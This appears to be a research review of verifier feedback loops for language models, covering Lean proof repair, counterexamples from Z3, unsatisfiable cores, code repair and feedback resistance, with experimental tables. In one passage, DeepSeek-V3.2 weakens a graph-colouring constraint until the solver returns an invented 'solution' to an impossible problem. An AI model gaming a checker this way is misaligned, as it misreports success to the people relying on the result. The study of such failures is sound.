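Tests aren't a sound verifier, because they check a program on a limited list of inputs. In İşcan's experiment, resampling produced programs that passed the visible tests for 42 problems, but programs that also passed the hidden tests for only 26 of those. Of Jha's 488 wrong programs, 212 passed every public test. A loop that relied on those tests would have returned these 212 programs to the user as correct, without giving the model any feedback on them.

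Incomplete tests also affect the comparison with resampling, because fresh samples are more varied than the loop's revisions and so have more chances to pass by luck. In Verma's study, the loop stopped when a program passed the same tests that determined the score, so any incorrect program that passed by luck counted as a success, whereas a sound verifier would have rejected it.

Tests and proof checkers also give different feedback. A failed test shows one input that produces a wrong output, and the model has to work out why. A proof checker can point to the step that fails and the rule it breaks. The programming studies are therefore good evidence about how models react to their own failed answers, which depends more on the prompt than on the checker, but weak evidence about how useful a formal verifier's messages are.

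### The same controls with a proof checker

Li and Li ran the closest test so far with a formal verifier, Lean. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose open model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model trained to write proofs. The problems came from MiniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, and Li and Li kept only those that Qwen rarely solved.

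For each problem in their main experiment, they chose one failed proof and its error message. They then wrote several retry prompts that contained different parts of this material and drew four proofs from each prompt. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the four. The table gives the number solved. From the third row on, every prompt has both the instruction and the notice.

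| The prompt contains the theorem and... | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 15 | 29 |
| an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| the instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| also the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| also the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| also the failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
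| also the error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| also a similar error from another problem, without the proof | 47 | 32 |
| also another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Showing Qwen its own failed proof cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18. Adding the correct error message raised it to 40, while adding an error of the same type and similar length from another problem raised it only to 27. But with the instruction alone, Qwen solved 45, so the complete feedback prompt had no advantage over asking again. The difference between 40 and 45 could be due to chance, and almost the same number of individual proofs passed (106 and 110 of 668).

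DeepSeek-Prover did much worse when its prompt included its own failed proof, and the error message didn't help. It solved 12 problems with full feedback and 34 with the instruction alone.

The models again anchored on their failed proofs when their scores fell. Qwen reproduced its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of samples and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt contained another theorem's failed proof instead, the rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and the scores recovered. This rules out the explanation that any failed proof in the prompt distracts the model. It doesn't prove that copying lowers the scores, since a narrower search could cause both.

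When the prompt left out the failed proof, a correct error message helped neither model more than a wrong one. This makes sense, because an error message about a particular line is of little use without that line.

Small changes of wording mattered as much as the feedback did. Adding the one-sentence instruction raised Qwen's score from 15 to 45. If a loop included this sentence in its backprompts but not in its baseline, a gain from the sentence alone would look like a gain from feedback. Li and Li also tried putting each of five meaningless strings, such as "Ennui inward evacuates catchier sequel tubing lubbers," in front of the instruction, and the scores ranged from 42 to 49. So a difference of a few problems between two prompts in the table is no reason to prefer one of them.

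### Obsolete syntax

Much of Qwen's recovery came from correcting outdated syntax. In 50 of the 167 problems, the failed proof used syntax from Lean 3, an older version of the language that the current checker rejects. The error message usually pointed to `begin`, a keyword that Lean 4 no longer uses.

Of these 50 problems, Qwen solved 21 when given the instruction and the failure notice, 8 when it also saw its failed proof, and 25 when it saw both the proof and the error message. Seeing the failed proof led Qwen to write more Lean 3, with the keyword `begin` appearing in 73.5% of its samples, compared with 32.5% without the proof. Adding the error message largely undid this. Of the other 117 problems, Qwen solved 12, 10 and 15 under the same three conditions, differences too small to tell from chance. With the instruction alone, it solved 31 of the 50, more than under any of those conditions,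 and 14 of the 117, about as many.

So Qwen's gain of 22 problems from the error message came mostly from correcting its use of the wrong version of Lean. The feedback was useful, but asking for Lean 4 syntax in the original prompt might achieve much of the same gain with almost no extra computation. Li and Li didn't test this.

Changes to Lean may also explain why DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing. Lean's error messages on its proofs flagged 18 theorem names as unknown, all of which had been valid in the 2024 version of Lean's mathematical library. One of them, `add_right_neg`, is now `add_neg_cancel`. Being told that a name is unknown doesn't help the model much if it never learned the new one.

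### Sixty-four attempts

One retry may be too few to show a loop's benefit, so Li and Li also ran loops of up to 64 attempts. They tested each model on its own set of 11 problems and ran every loop ten times per problem. The prompt held as many recent attempts as would fit, about seven for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. The table gives the share of runs that found a proof. For fresh attempts, this share is estimated from 640 samples per problem.

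| Method | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts with the instruction | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| History of failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and other problems' errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Errors only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Other problems' errors only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

For Qwen, correct error messages roughly doubled the success of a loop that kept its failed proofs, and wrong ones didn't help. With correct messages, this loop kept pace with resampling for the first four attempts (25.5% and 23.8%, respectively) and then fell behind. About two-thirds of its retries exactly repeated an earlier proof. A loop that left the failed proofs out of its history almost never repeated one, and it did about as well as resampling.

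With only 11 problems, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference between Qwen's full-feedback loop and resampling runs from 41.8 points behind to 5.3 points ahead, so the two could be equal. For DeepSeek-Prover, the loop is behind resampling across the whole interval. Li and Li also drew a second set of 640 fresh samples per problem for Qwen, and the resampling estimate for 64 attempts was 4.2 points higher, which gives a rough idea of how much the baseline varies.

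The same number of attempts takes more input tokens with feedback than without. For Qwen, a retry with the history of proofs and errors had about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. When Li and Li gave each method a total of 200,000 tokens, the full-feedback loop trailed resampling by 25.9 points on Qwen and 73.5 on DeepSeek-Prover. The comparison is most favourable to feedback when only generated tokens count. On that measure, Qwen's loop matched resampling at 20,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-Prover's still trailed by 28.2 points at 5,000.

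Li and Li recommend discarding the failed proof, because keeping it harmed results on both models. They tested two open models, one of which did not reason before answering, on problems chosen for being hard. The loops also pasted in raw attempts, which a more careful meta-controller might summarise.

### When a second model makes the repair

A loop can give the repair to a second model instead of asking the first to reconsider its own work. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) applied this to single steps of a Lean proof. A small model proposed several candidates for the next step. When Lean rejected one, a separate model, trained on broken proofs and their corrections, tried to fix it using the error message.

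With the number of original candidates held equal, one round of repair raised the share of 1,990 theorems proved by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, and more rounds added little. With five candidates per step, for example, the share rose from 29.9% to 33.5%. But generating extra candidates did slightly better than repair in about the same time. A run with eight candidates and no repair proved 34.8% and averaged 201 seconds per theorem, while the run with five candidates and one repair averaged 192 seconds.

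With a single candidate per step, repair added almost no time and raised the score from 7.1% to 9.0%. With eight candidates and one repair, the system reached 38.7% in 367 seconds, but no run without repair took that long, so it isn't clear what more candidates would have achieved in the same time. The experiment also differs slightly from blind resampling, because the proposing model always listed its most probable candidates instead of drawing them at random.

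### What is known about current models

No published experiment seems to have given the strongest models of late 2026 a formal verifier and compared real feedback with both blind resampling and a placebo. Anchoring did less harm to the stronger models Verma tested, which is a reason to expect feedback to compare better for frontier models.

The closest evidence favours feedback. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) used three models in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*. These included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, neither of which is its maker's most capable model. The models wrote lists of rules for controllers, such as one that steers a robot across a grid with a moving obstacle. A program called PRISM then computed the worst-case probability that the controller would meet each requirement.

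In one case the robot had to avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7, and the rules achieved only 0.187. The feedback identified a position from which many runs failed, the rule that applied there, and the collision risk of each move. Claude then added a condition to that rule that excluded risky moves. On randomly generated grids, the share of cases that ended with a verified controller was about 14 percentage points higher for loops with feedback than for independent restarts. The gap was smaller on grids with a regular layout.

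These prompts also contained the earlier failed rule lists, so showing a model its failures doesn't always make a loop worse than starting again. One possible reason is that PRISM gives graded results. A controller that reaches 0.65 when it needs 0.7 may be one small edit from success, in which case it helps to stay close to it. A failed Lean proof has no such score to show whether the approach is nearly right or hopeless.

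*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares self-repair with five fresh samples on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, for four models from 2024 and 2025. Self-repair matched or beat resampling for every model except the smallest (8 billion parameters), and used between 11% and 54% fewer tokens. But the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the fresh samples at 0.8, so the methods differed in more than feedback. A model's answer at temperature 0 is often better than a random sample, which would favor self-repair.

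For proofs, Li and Li cite *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena et al., 2026), in which frontier models cost less and needed fewer samples when they refined their proofs over several rounds than when they made repeated single attempts. The agent could also search Lean's library and managed what stayed in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compiler's messages.

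*Par for the Proof* (2026) studies a frontier model that shortens existing Lean proofs, with the compiler checking and scoring each rewrite. Over 25 preliminary runs and four final ones, the score tracked the number of checked attempts the budget allowed, not the information or structure the agent received. The agent saw the compiler's results in every run, so this is evidence that information beyond these results added little, but it doesn't show how the agent would have done without them.

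## Which kinds of feedback help, and for which models?

The kind of feedback message can make a large difference to a loop's score, even when the loop does worse than blind resampling. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model, the checker and the number of rounds the same, and change only what the model receives after a rejection. In some experiments, the best message has led to scores more than 40 points higher than the worst, while in others extra detail has lowered the score. Most of these studies have no resampling control, so their results can be used to rank the messages but not to show that the loop beats resampling.

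### A concrete case that breaks the answer

The largest effect comes from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026). In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine into formulas for the solver Z3. One requirement, for example, is that an alarm must sound if a bolus is active and more than 400 mL has been infused. Hall and Eiers also prepared 65 questions, each describing a state of the machine and asking which actions are mandatory. The model answers by setting named variables, such as whether the alarm is on.

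To check an answer $a$ to a question about situation $s$, Z3 looks for a state of the machine that satisfies

$$M \land s \land \neg a,$$

where $M$ stands for all the requirements together. Such a state obeys every requirement and fits the situation, but contradicts the answer. If no such state exists, the answer follows from the requirements and the system accepts it. Otherwise the state Z3 finds is a *counterexample*.

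The model had one attempt and up to five repairs, with four kinds of reply to a wrong answer.

| Reply after a rejection | First attempt correct | Wrong answers repaired | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49.2% | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| Generic rejection | 53.8% | 10.0% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 97.1% | 98.5% |

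First attempts were about equally good in all four conditions, so the gap opened during the repairs. With a counterexample, the model fixed 34 of its 35 wrong answers. (The 59.4% in the third row doesn't quite fit the other two figures there, which imply about 63%, but the ranking is the same either way.)

Counterexamples probably worked so well here because they nearly contain the answer. Suppose the bolus is active, 450 mL has been infused, and the model answers that the alarm stays off. Every state that obeys the requirements has the alarm on, so the counterexample does too, and the model only needs to copy that value. If the model instead answers that the alarm is on when no rule requires it, Z3 returns a permitted state with the alarm off. A list of violated requirements helps less with this mistake, because an unnecessary alarm may not violate anything. In 21 of the 65 questions, no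 requirement applied.

Hall and Eiers conclude that the counterexample drives the repairs, which is a fair reading of the last two rows. The first row is a poor resampling baseline, though, because the model ran at temperature 0 and five more tries without feedback were unlikely to produce a different answer. Fresh samples at a higher temperature would probably have scored above 55.4%.

### Where the fault is, and what would work instead

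A counterexample both locates a fault and suggests a replacement. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested these two kinds of help separately on 50 small text adventures, each with three rooms and a goal that takes two steps. The model writes a plan of up to four typed commands and gets four calls in total to find a winning plan.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (the program numbers commands from zero). The other three messages, shown in the table, gave more detail.

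| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: games won | Llama 3.1 8B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 14 | 8 |
| Labelled location and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in named fields | 36 | 29 |

The failure's location alone added almost nothing, partly because the raw message already included the number of the failing command. The list of up to 12 valid commands added 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. It didn't matter whether the information came as prose or as named fields.

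In the spork game, the list included "take spork from type 4 chest". The model put that command in its next plan and won. Its first plan had contained only "take spork", so some of the gain may come from learning the exact wording the game accepts. A longer initial prompt could have supplied that wording more efficiently.

More attempts didn't make up for poor feedback. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four when given the raw error and 11 or 12 when given the valid commands, whether it had four, six or eight calls. These runs always took the model's most probable answer, but Ray and Goyal found a similar gap when they sampled at temperature 0.3 (17 wins in 60 runs with the raw error, 44 with the named fields). They did not include blind resampling.

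The calendar experiment in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* gives a similar ranking for GPT-4o-mini. A bare "This time doesn't work" led to consistently lower scores than a list of every clash, while naming just the first clash did about as well as the full list. The researchers tested the shorter message in case a long list overloaded the model, but found no sign of that. The extra clashes were probably redundant, since one is enough to rule out the proposed hour and the model has everyone's calendar in its prompt. One error also worked as well as all of them in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld test. Stopping at the first error makes sense for plans for another reason, because everything after it starts from a state that never arises. The calendar study had no resampling control.

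### When the solver finds no solution

In some systems, the model only formalizes the problem and a solver searches for the answer. When the solver reports "no solution", it can't return a valid alternative or a counterexample as feedback. The report is also ambiguous, because either the problem really has no solution or the model added a constraint that the user never asked for.

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, responds to an unsatisfiable verdict with a *minimal unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. Suppose the model has translated a request for a three-day roster into six constraints that no roster can satisfy. The procedure tries leaving out each constraint in turn. If there is still no valid roster, the constraint wasn't needed for the conflict, and the procedure deletes it for good. If a roster becomes possible,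 the procedure puts the constraint back.

| Constraint left out | Is a roster now possible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday needs one person | Yes | Keep |
| 2. Tuesday needs two people | Yes | Keep |
| 3. Wednesday needs two people | Yes | Keep |
| 4. Ann works at most two days | Yes | Keep |
| 5. Ben works at most two days | No | Delete |
| 6. Ben is away on Monday | Yes | Keep |

The procedure deletes constraint 5 because the schedule is still impossible without it. Ann and Ben must both work on Tuesday and Wednesday, which uses up Ann's two days, and Ben can't cover Monday whatever his limit is. The other five constraints form the core. One pass is enough, because a constraint that was necessary in a larger set stays necessary after later deletions. A different order can give a different core. If the procedure had tried constraint 6 before constraint 5, it would have deleted 6,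 since five shifts don't fit into four working days.

If the user had asked for only one person on Wednesday, constraint 3 would be the mistranslation. It appears in both cores because removing it alone makes a roster possible. A core doesn't show which of its constraints is wrong, so the model has to compare each one with the user's request. Once the model corrects constraint 3, Ann can work Monday and Tuesday, and Ben can work Tuesday and Wednesday.

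The procedure needs one quick solver call per constraint and uses only the model's own program, so it can't leak the right answer. In one of Sarkar's test problems, with six workers and five days, the core consisted of seven constraints, which were the staffing rule for the last day and the six limits on each worker's days. The model identified that its rule for the last day was stricter than the problem text, relaxed it, and got a valid roster on the next solve.

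### What the core changed

Sarkar tested the method on 77 problems of seven types, including graph colouring, seating and duty scheduling. Fourteen of the problems had no solution. The solver, clingo, reads programs written in answer set programming, a language for listing possible choices and the constraints that rule some of them out. Two versions of the loop allowed up to three repairs. One returned only the solver's own message, and the other returned the core.

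The difference was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, the weaker of the two models by Sarkar's account. It invented solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%) with the plain message, but to only one (7%) with the core. One problem was to use three colours for four regions that all border each other. Given only the message that there was no answer, the model weakened the rule that neighbours must have different colours until the solver returned a "solution" in which two neighbours had the same colour. With the core, it left the rule unchanged, and the system correctly reported that the problem was impossible.

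When DeepSeek answered directly, with no solver, it invented no solutions, so the loop with the plain message created the problem that the core message mostly removed. The core may not explain all of that improvement, because only the core message also told the model to leave its program unchanged if the problem was infeasible. In the colouring example, the core was just the rule that neighbours need different colours, so it can't have narrowed the search much. Permission to report failure may explain a good part of the improvement. Testing a message with the advice but no core would have shown how much the advice helped.

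The core made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B, the stronger model. Neither version of the loop invented a solution, and their scores differed by one problem.

| Method (Gemma 4 31B) | Correct, of 77 problems | Impossible problems given a solution, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% | 3 |
| Chain-of-thought (reason first, then answer) | 98.7% | 0 |
| Solver, no repair | 84.4% | 0 |
| Solver, plain error message | 88.3% | 0 |
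| Solver, core | 89.6% | 0 |

Plain chain-of-thought beat every version that used the solver, entirely because of duty scheduling. Gemma's translations were wrong on all 12 duty-scheduling problems and right on every problem of the other six types. With the core, the loop fixed four of those 12. Chain-of-thought solved all 12, and its only error was on a 90-point graph-colouring problem, which the solver got right.

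Sarkar attributes the failure to counting, since a duty roster requires counting the workers on each day and the days for each worker, whereas most of the other constraints are local. This explanation fits the worked examples, but knapsack problems also involve a total, and Gemma translated all of them correctly. Sarkar acknowledges that a different prompt, or one with a worked example of counting, might have closed part of the gap.

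The paper's case for the solver rests more on its proofs than on its accuracy. When clingo returns an optimal answer or reports that none exists, that result is proved for the program it received. But DeepSeek's 11 invented solutions also came from clingo, because the proof applies to the original problem only if the model translated it correctly. The two solver loops also needed several model calls per problem, and the study did not test asking for a fresh translation after each failure.

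### Counterexamples written by a model

A verifier often reports that a proof failed without giving a case that breaks it. ExVerus had a language model write a query so that Z3 could find such a case. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) removed Z3 from this step and trained TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write the counterexample itself. In training, the model wrote a counterexample and then a proof, and it received its main reward when the proof passed Verus.

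One example is a program that reads a list of prices and finds the largest profit from buying once and selling later. The faulty invariant required the best profit so far to be at least as large as the profit from any pair of days, including days the program hadn't yet reached. Verus reported only that the invariant failed before the loop. TopoVerus gave a counterexample with the prices 5, 3 and 7. Before the loop starts, the recorded profit is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2, so the invariant is false. The repair is to restrict it to the days already processed.

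To test whether such counterexamples help other models, Sun and colleagues had three models try to repair a fixed set of 118 failed proofs, each with its error message. The models also received a diagnosis from either TopoVerus or a version of the same model trained to explain the failure in ordinary reasoning.

| Repair model | Repaired with an ordinary explanation | Repaired with a counterexample |
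|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13.6% | 15.3% |

The 64.3% relative improvement that the paper highlights is DeepSeek's rise from 14 repaired proofs to 23. Sonnet also gained nine proofs, and Qwen gained two. The best combination left 61% of the proofs unrepaired. The table compares two kinds of diagnosis, so it doesn't show how the models would have done with Verus's error message alone or by starting over.

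Nothing checks these counterexamples, and they can be wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a binary search proof that lacked three basic invariants about the range of its indices. The counterexample contradicted itself by citing position 1 against a claim that covered only position 2. Once the proof had those invariants and only one error remained, a counterexample with the list 1, 3, 5 and target 5 exposed the exact error, a "less than or equal" that should have been "less than". Sun and colleagues therefore also rewarded the model for establishing the basic invariants first, which raised its score on 471 problems from 53.7% to 61.6% for a single chain of repairs.

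Explanations worked better than counterexamples in a related test on ordinary programs. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model reviews another model's code and returns a verdict, a diagnosis in words and, if it can, a program that generates an input on which the code fails. Giving the verdict and diagnosis worked better than giving the verdict and generator in 10 of 12 settings. Adding the generator to the diagnosis helped in only three settings, by at most 1.6 points.

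This looks like the opposite of Hall and Eiers' result, but the two kinds of counterexample differ a lot. Z3 could supply a concrete state for every rejected answer, in the same variables as the answer. The reviewing model supplied a generator in only 27.4% of reviews in the GPT-OSS-120B runs and 50.8% in the runs with a Qwen model, and each generator was source code that the other model had to work through.

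### When more detail doesn't help

The clearest evidence against detailed feedback comes from the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 of these puzzles. After a failure, the model got up to three more attempts, each starting from its last valid position. In the control condition, the model received that position as a new puzzle, with no mention of the failure. The "specific" message named the error, such as an invalid move. The "suggestive" message also gave the length of the shortest solution, which an exact search program had calculated.

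The effect of more detailed feedback on GPT-5-Thinking depended on the original prompt. When the prompt demonstrated a search procedure, more detail raised the score, from 30% on the first attempt to 68% with the suggestive message. When the prompt had worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, each increase in detail lowered the score, as it did for GPT-5-mini. A target length may be more useful to a model that is already comparing paths by length, though the experiment didn't test this.

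Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did no better with feedback than in the control, where they received no information about the failure. Both peaked at 18%, or nine of 50 puzzles, in the control, and Gemini matched that with the search prompt and the most detailed message. Llama 3.1 8B solved nothing under any condition. With only 50 puzzles, a difference of two or three could easily be chance, so the declines are weaker evidence than GPT-5-Thinking's 38-point gain, which also includes the benefit of extra attempts and saved progress.

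Schepanowski and Ling then supplied a list of valid moves at every turn, like the lists that worked so well in the text adventures, but no model solved any puzzle. One likely reason is that the adventures needed only two steps, so a model that knew the valid commands had little left to work out. An 8-puzzle can take up to 31 moves, and a list of legal moves doesn't show which one leads to the goal. The model also chose one move per call and, of its earlier moves, could see only the last. GPT-5-Thinking ended up looping in every run.

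In code repair, telling a model only that its code is wrong can work better than some kinds of more detailed feedback. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on faulty Python programs with different kinds of feedback. On average, the models repaired 57.9% of the programs when they saw the failing tests and 53.1% when the message was just "The code is wrong. Please fix it." They repaired 49.2% with reports from a code analysis tool, which include complaints about style, and 48.8% with advice from a language model that hadn't seen the correct program. They repaired 62.9% with advice from a model that had seen the correct program, but a loop in practice wouldn't have that program.

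Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, 2026) repeated part of an earlier version of this study with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing one repair attempt per program. Test results were again the most effective feedback, with scores of 60.4% for GPT-4o and 66.6% for Claude, three to four points above the bare rejection. For GPT-4o, this advantage came entirely from the harder programs, functions from real projects (42.1% against 35.7%), while the bare rejection did slightly better on short exercises (79.3% against 78.7%).

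The ranking changed when Lalonde and colleagues moved to Java, with GPT-4o-mini as the repair model. Of 50 programs with faulty logic, the model repaired 43 after a bare rejection and 41 after seeing the test results. Of 50 programs that didn't compile, it repaired 47 after seeing the compiler's message and 46 after a bare rejection. Neither difference is statistically significant. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that their Java tests gave too little information, since the tests checked only whether a condition was true and didn't print the value the program had produced. The faults, which GPT-4o-mini had inserted itself, were also easy to fix. It repaired 86% of the programs with faulty logic after a bare rejection, which left little room for a better message to help.

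### The model and its first attempt

Detailed feedback is of little use to a model that can't work out the correction. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested this by having models write classical algorithms together with proofs of correctness. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, Gemini's pass rate nearly tripled over 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, typically stopped improving by the third round. With the same compute, repairing its earlier attempts did not significantly beat generating new ones, and often did worse. Gemini was not included in that comparison, so its gain may come partly from the extra attempts.

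Smaller models do gain when the message leaves them little to work out. Llama 3.1 8B more than tripled its wins in the text adventures when it could pick a command from a list, but it solved no 8-puzzles, whatever message it received. Results for Qwen3.6-27B were mixed. In Li and Li's experiment, Lean's error messages helped it repair its own failed proofs but gave it no advantage over fresh attempts.

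Models with similar first scores can gain very different amounts from feedback. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) compares models with and without a verifier's diagnostics on the same tasks. Without feedback, Anthropic's Opus scored 54.5% and the Chinese model GLM scored 53.0%. With it, Opus reached 97.5% and GLM 79.5%. The study compares these results only with the first answers, so it doesn't separate the effect of the diagnostics from the effect of revising, but both models had the same chance to revise.

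How close the failed answer is to a correct one seems to matter more, as the gains in Logistics and trip planning suggested. In the equivalence study, the models eventually repaired 79% of the rejected proofs that were readable and reached the right conclusion but contained an invalid step (125 of 159). The study's totals imply that they repaired only about 39% of the other rejected proofs.

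## Why do models fail to act on correct feedback?

A model may answer wrongly again after correct feedback because it did not understand the feedback, could not use it, repeated its old answer despite understanding the feedback, or fixed the reported error but caused another. Each of these counts as one more failed attempt in the loop's score, but they need different remedies.

### Hints from a model that knows the answer

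Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to rule out bad feedback as an explanation. When a solver model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini compared its answer with the correct one, and with a full worked solution where one existed, and wrote a hint about the mistake. A filter masked the final answer if the hint contained it. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and hints in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. The nine tasks ranged from competition mathematics to trivia, and the solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

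Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the models would have scored by using every hint fully. On AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3–8%.

Better feedback did help. After ten rounds of hints, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" The AIME set has only 30 problems, so its gain amounts to eight more correct answers.

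The GPQA result with the bare message is more surprising. Each question has four options, so a model that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. After ten attempts, Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong. On each of those, at least seven attempts must have repeated a rejected option or given no readable answer. Jiang and colleagues saw the same repetition on other multiple-choice tasks, where models often stayed with one or two options whatever the feedback.

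OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds of feedback by cause. It attributed every remaining AIME failure, about 72% of those on TriviaQA and about 64% of those on MMLU Pro, a general knowledge test, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model didn't use a clear and accurate hint. It attributed most of the rest to faulty hints. Two human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

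The term "resistance" is too broad, though, because a solver can receive a hint that is clear to the judge and still be unable to do the calculation. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20% after ten rounds. Lack of ability probably explains some of these failures.

The researchers tested several explanations and found no support for them:

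- **Confidence.** The probability a model gave to its first answer did not predict whether it would correct the answer later.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 was no more stubborn about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Problems that need more steps were not clearly harder to correct.
- **The questions themselves.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

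Raising the temperature slightly each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved the scores. It worked better to also draw 25 answers per round, discard any that had already proved wrong, and pick one of the others at random. Scores still fell short of the reachable level, which suggests that repetition was only part of the problem. The study has no blind resampling control, and its models are now old, so the gaps may be a different size for current ones.

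### Less thinking with old answers in view

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines repetition more closely by comparing independent attempts with chains in which the model sees its earlier attempts. Across Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, independent attempts did better on both competition mathematics and programming. In theory a chain should do at least as well, because a model could always ignore the earlier attempts.

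Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that independent attempts benefit from a final selection step, such as a majority vote or choosing the program that passes the most tests. Applying the same step to the chains narrowed the gap in programming, because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one. But the gap remained even with a perfect judge choosing the best answer.

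Prompt length alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. When the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each programming problem, more than a chain's history usually contains, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without the extra text.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration, and there was direct evidence for it. The models reasoned much less when their prompts contained earlier solutions. With up to eight of them in the prompt, the reasoning averaged under 2,000 tokens, although its length was not limited. Solutions in a chain were also more similar to each other than independent solutions were. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program in rounds 5, 7 and 8, while the same test kept failing and the model kept receiving the same error.

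In a further experiment, having earlier solutions in the prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's score when it made a single attempt, but lowered it when it made many attempts and the best one counted. Earlier solutions can therefore make each attempt slightly better while making the attempts more alike, which leaves the verifier in a feedback loop fewer distinct solutions to choose from.

Models may repeat earlier solutions because of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what came next. In Qwen3-14B, these heads attended to all the earlier solutions, whether right or wrong. Gu and colleagues observed the heads but didn't disable them, so their study doesn't prove that the heads cause the repetition.

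Some of this is due to limited feedback rather than a failure to use it. In mathematics, the chains received only "Please re-answer" or a request to look for problems, so the model wasn't told whether its answer was wrong. In programming, most chains received errors only from a few public tests. When Gu and colleagues also gave the models errors from the hidden tests, chains caught up with independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model. A user wouldn't normally have the hidden tests, but a sound verifier gives the same kind of complete error report.

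### Did the model understand the message?

Repetition doesn't prove that a model misread the error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the two in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which made calls to software tools. Let $C$ be the conversation before a failed call $a$, and let $\pi(a \mid \cdot)$ be the probability that the model writes exactly that call next. Then

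$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{\pi(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}{\pi(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{\pi(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}.$$

The left side is the change in the log-probability of repeating the call once the prompt contains the call and its error message. In the neutral version, the reply acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. The first term on the right measures the effect of having the call in the prompt, and the last term measures the effect of the error message. If a model learned from the error, the left side would be negative.

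The total effect was positive for all six models. For the smallest model, it was 23.9, with 21.7 from the call itself and 2.2 from the message. Across the study, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

In a second experiment, on repairing Python programs, the error message slightly discouraged the model from repeating the failed program, but the program itself encouraged copying far more strongly. For a model with 360 million parameters, the message contributed −0.7 and the failed program +71.0.

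This explains which remedies worked. Rewording the message changed little, and telling the model not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Blocking the model from generating the exact failed text also reduces the copying.

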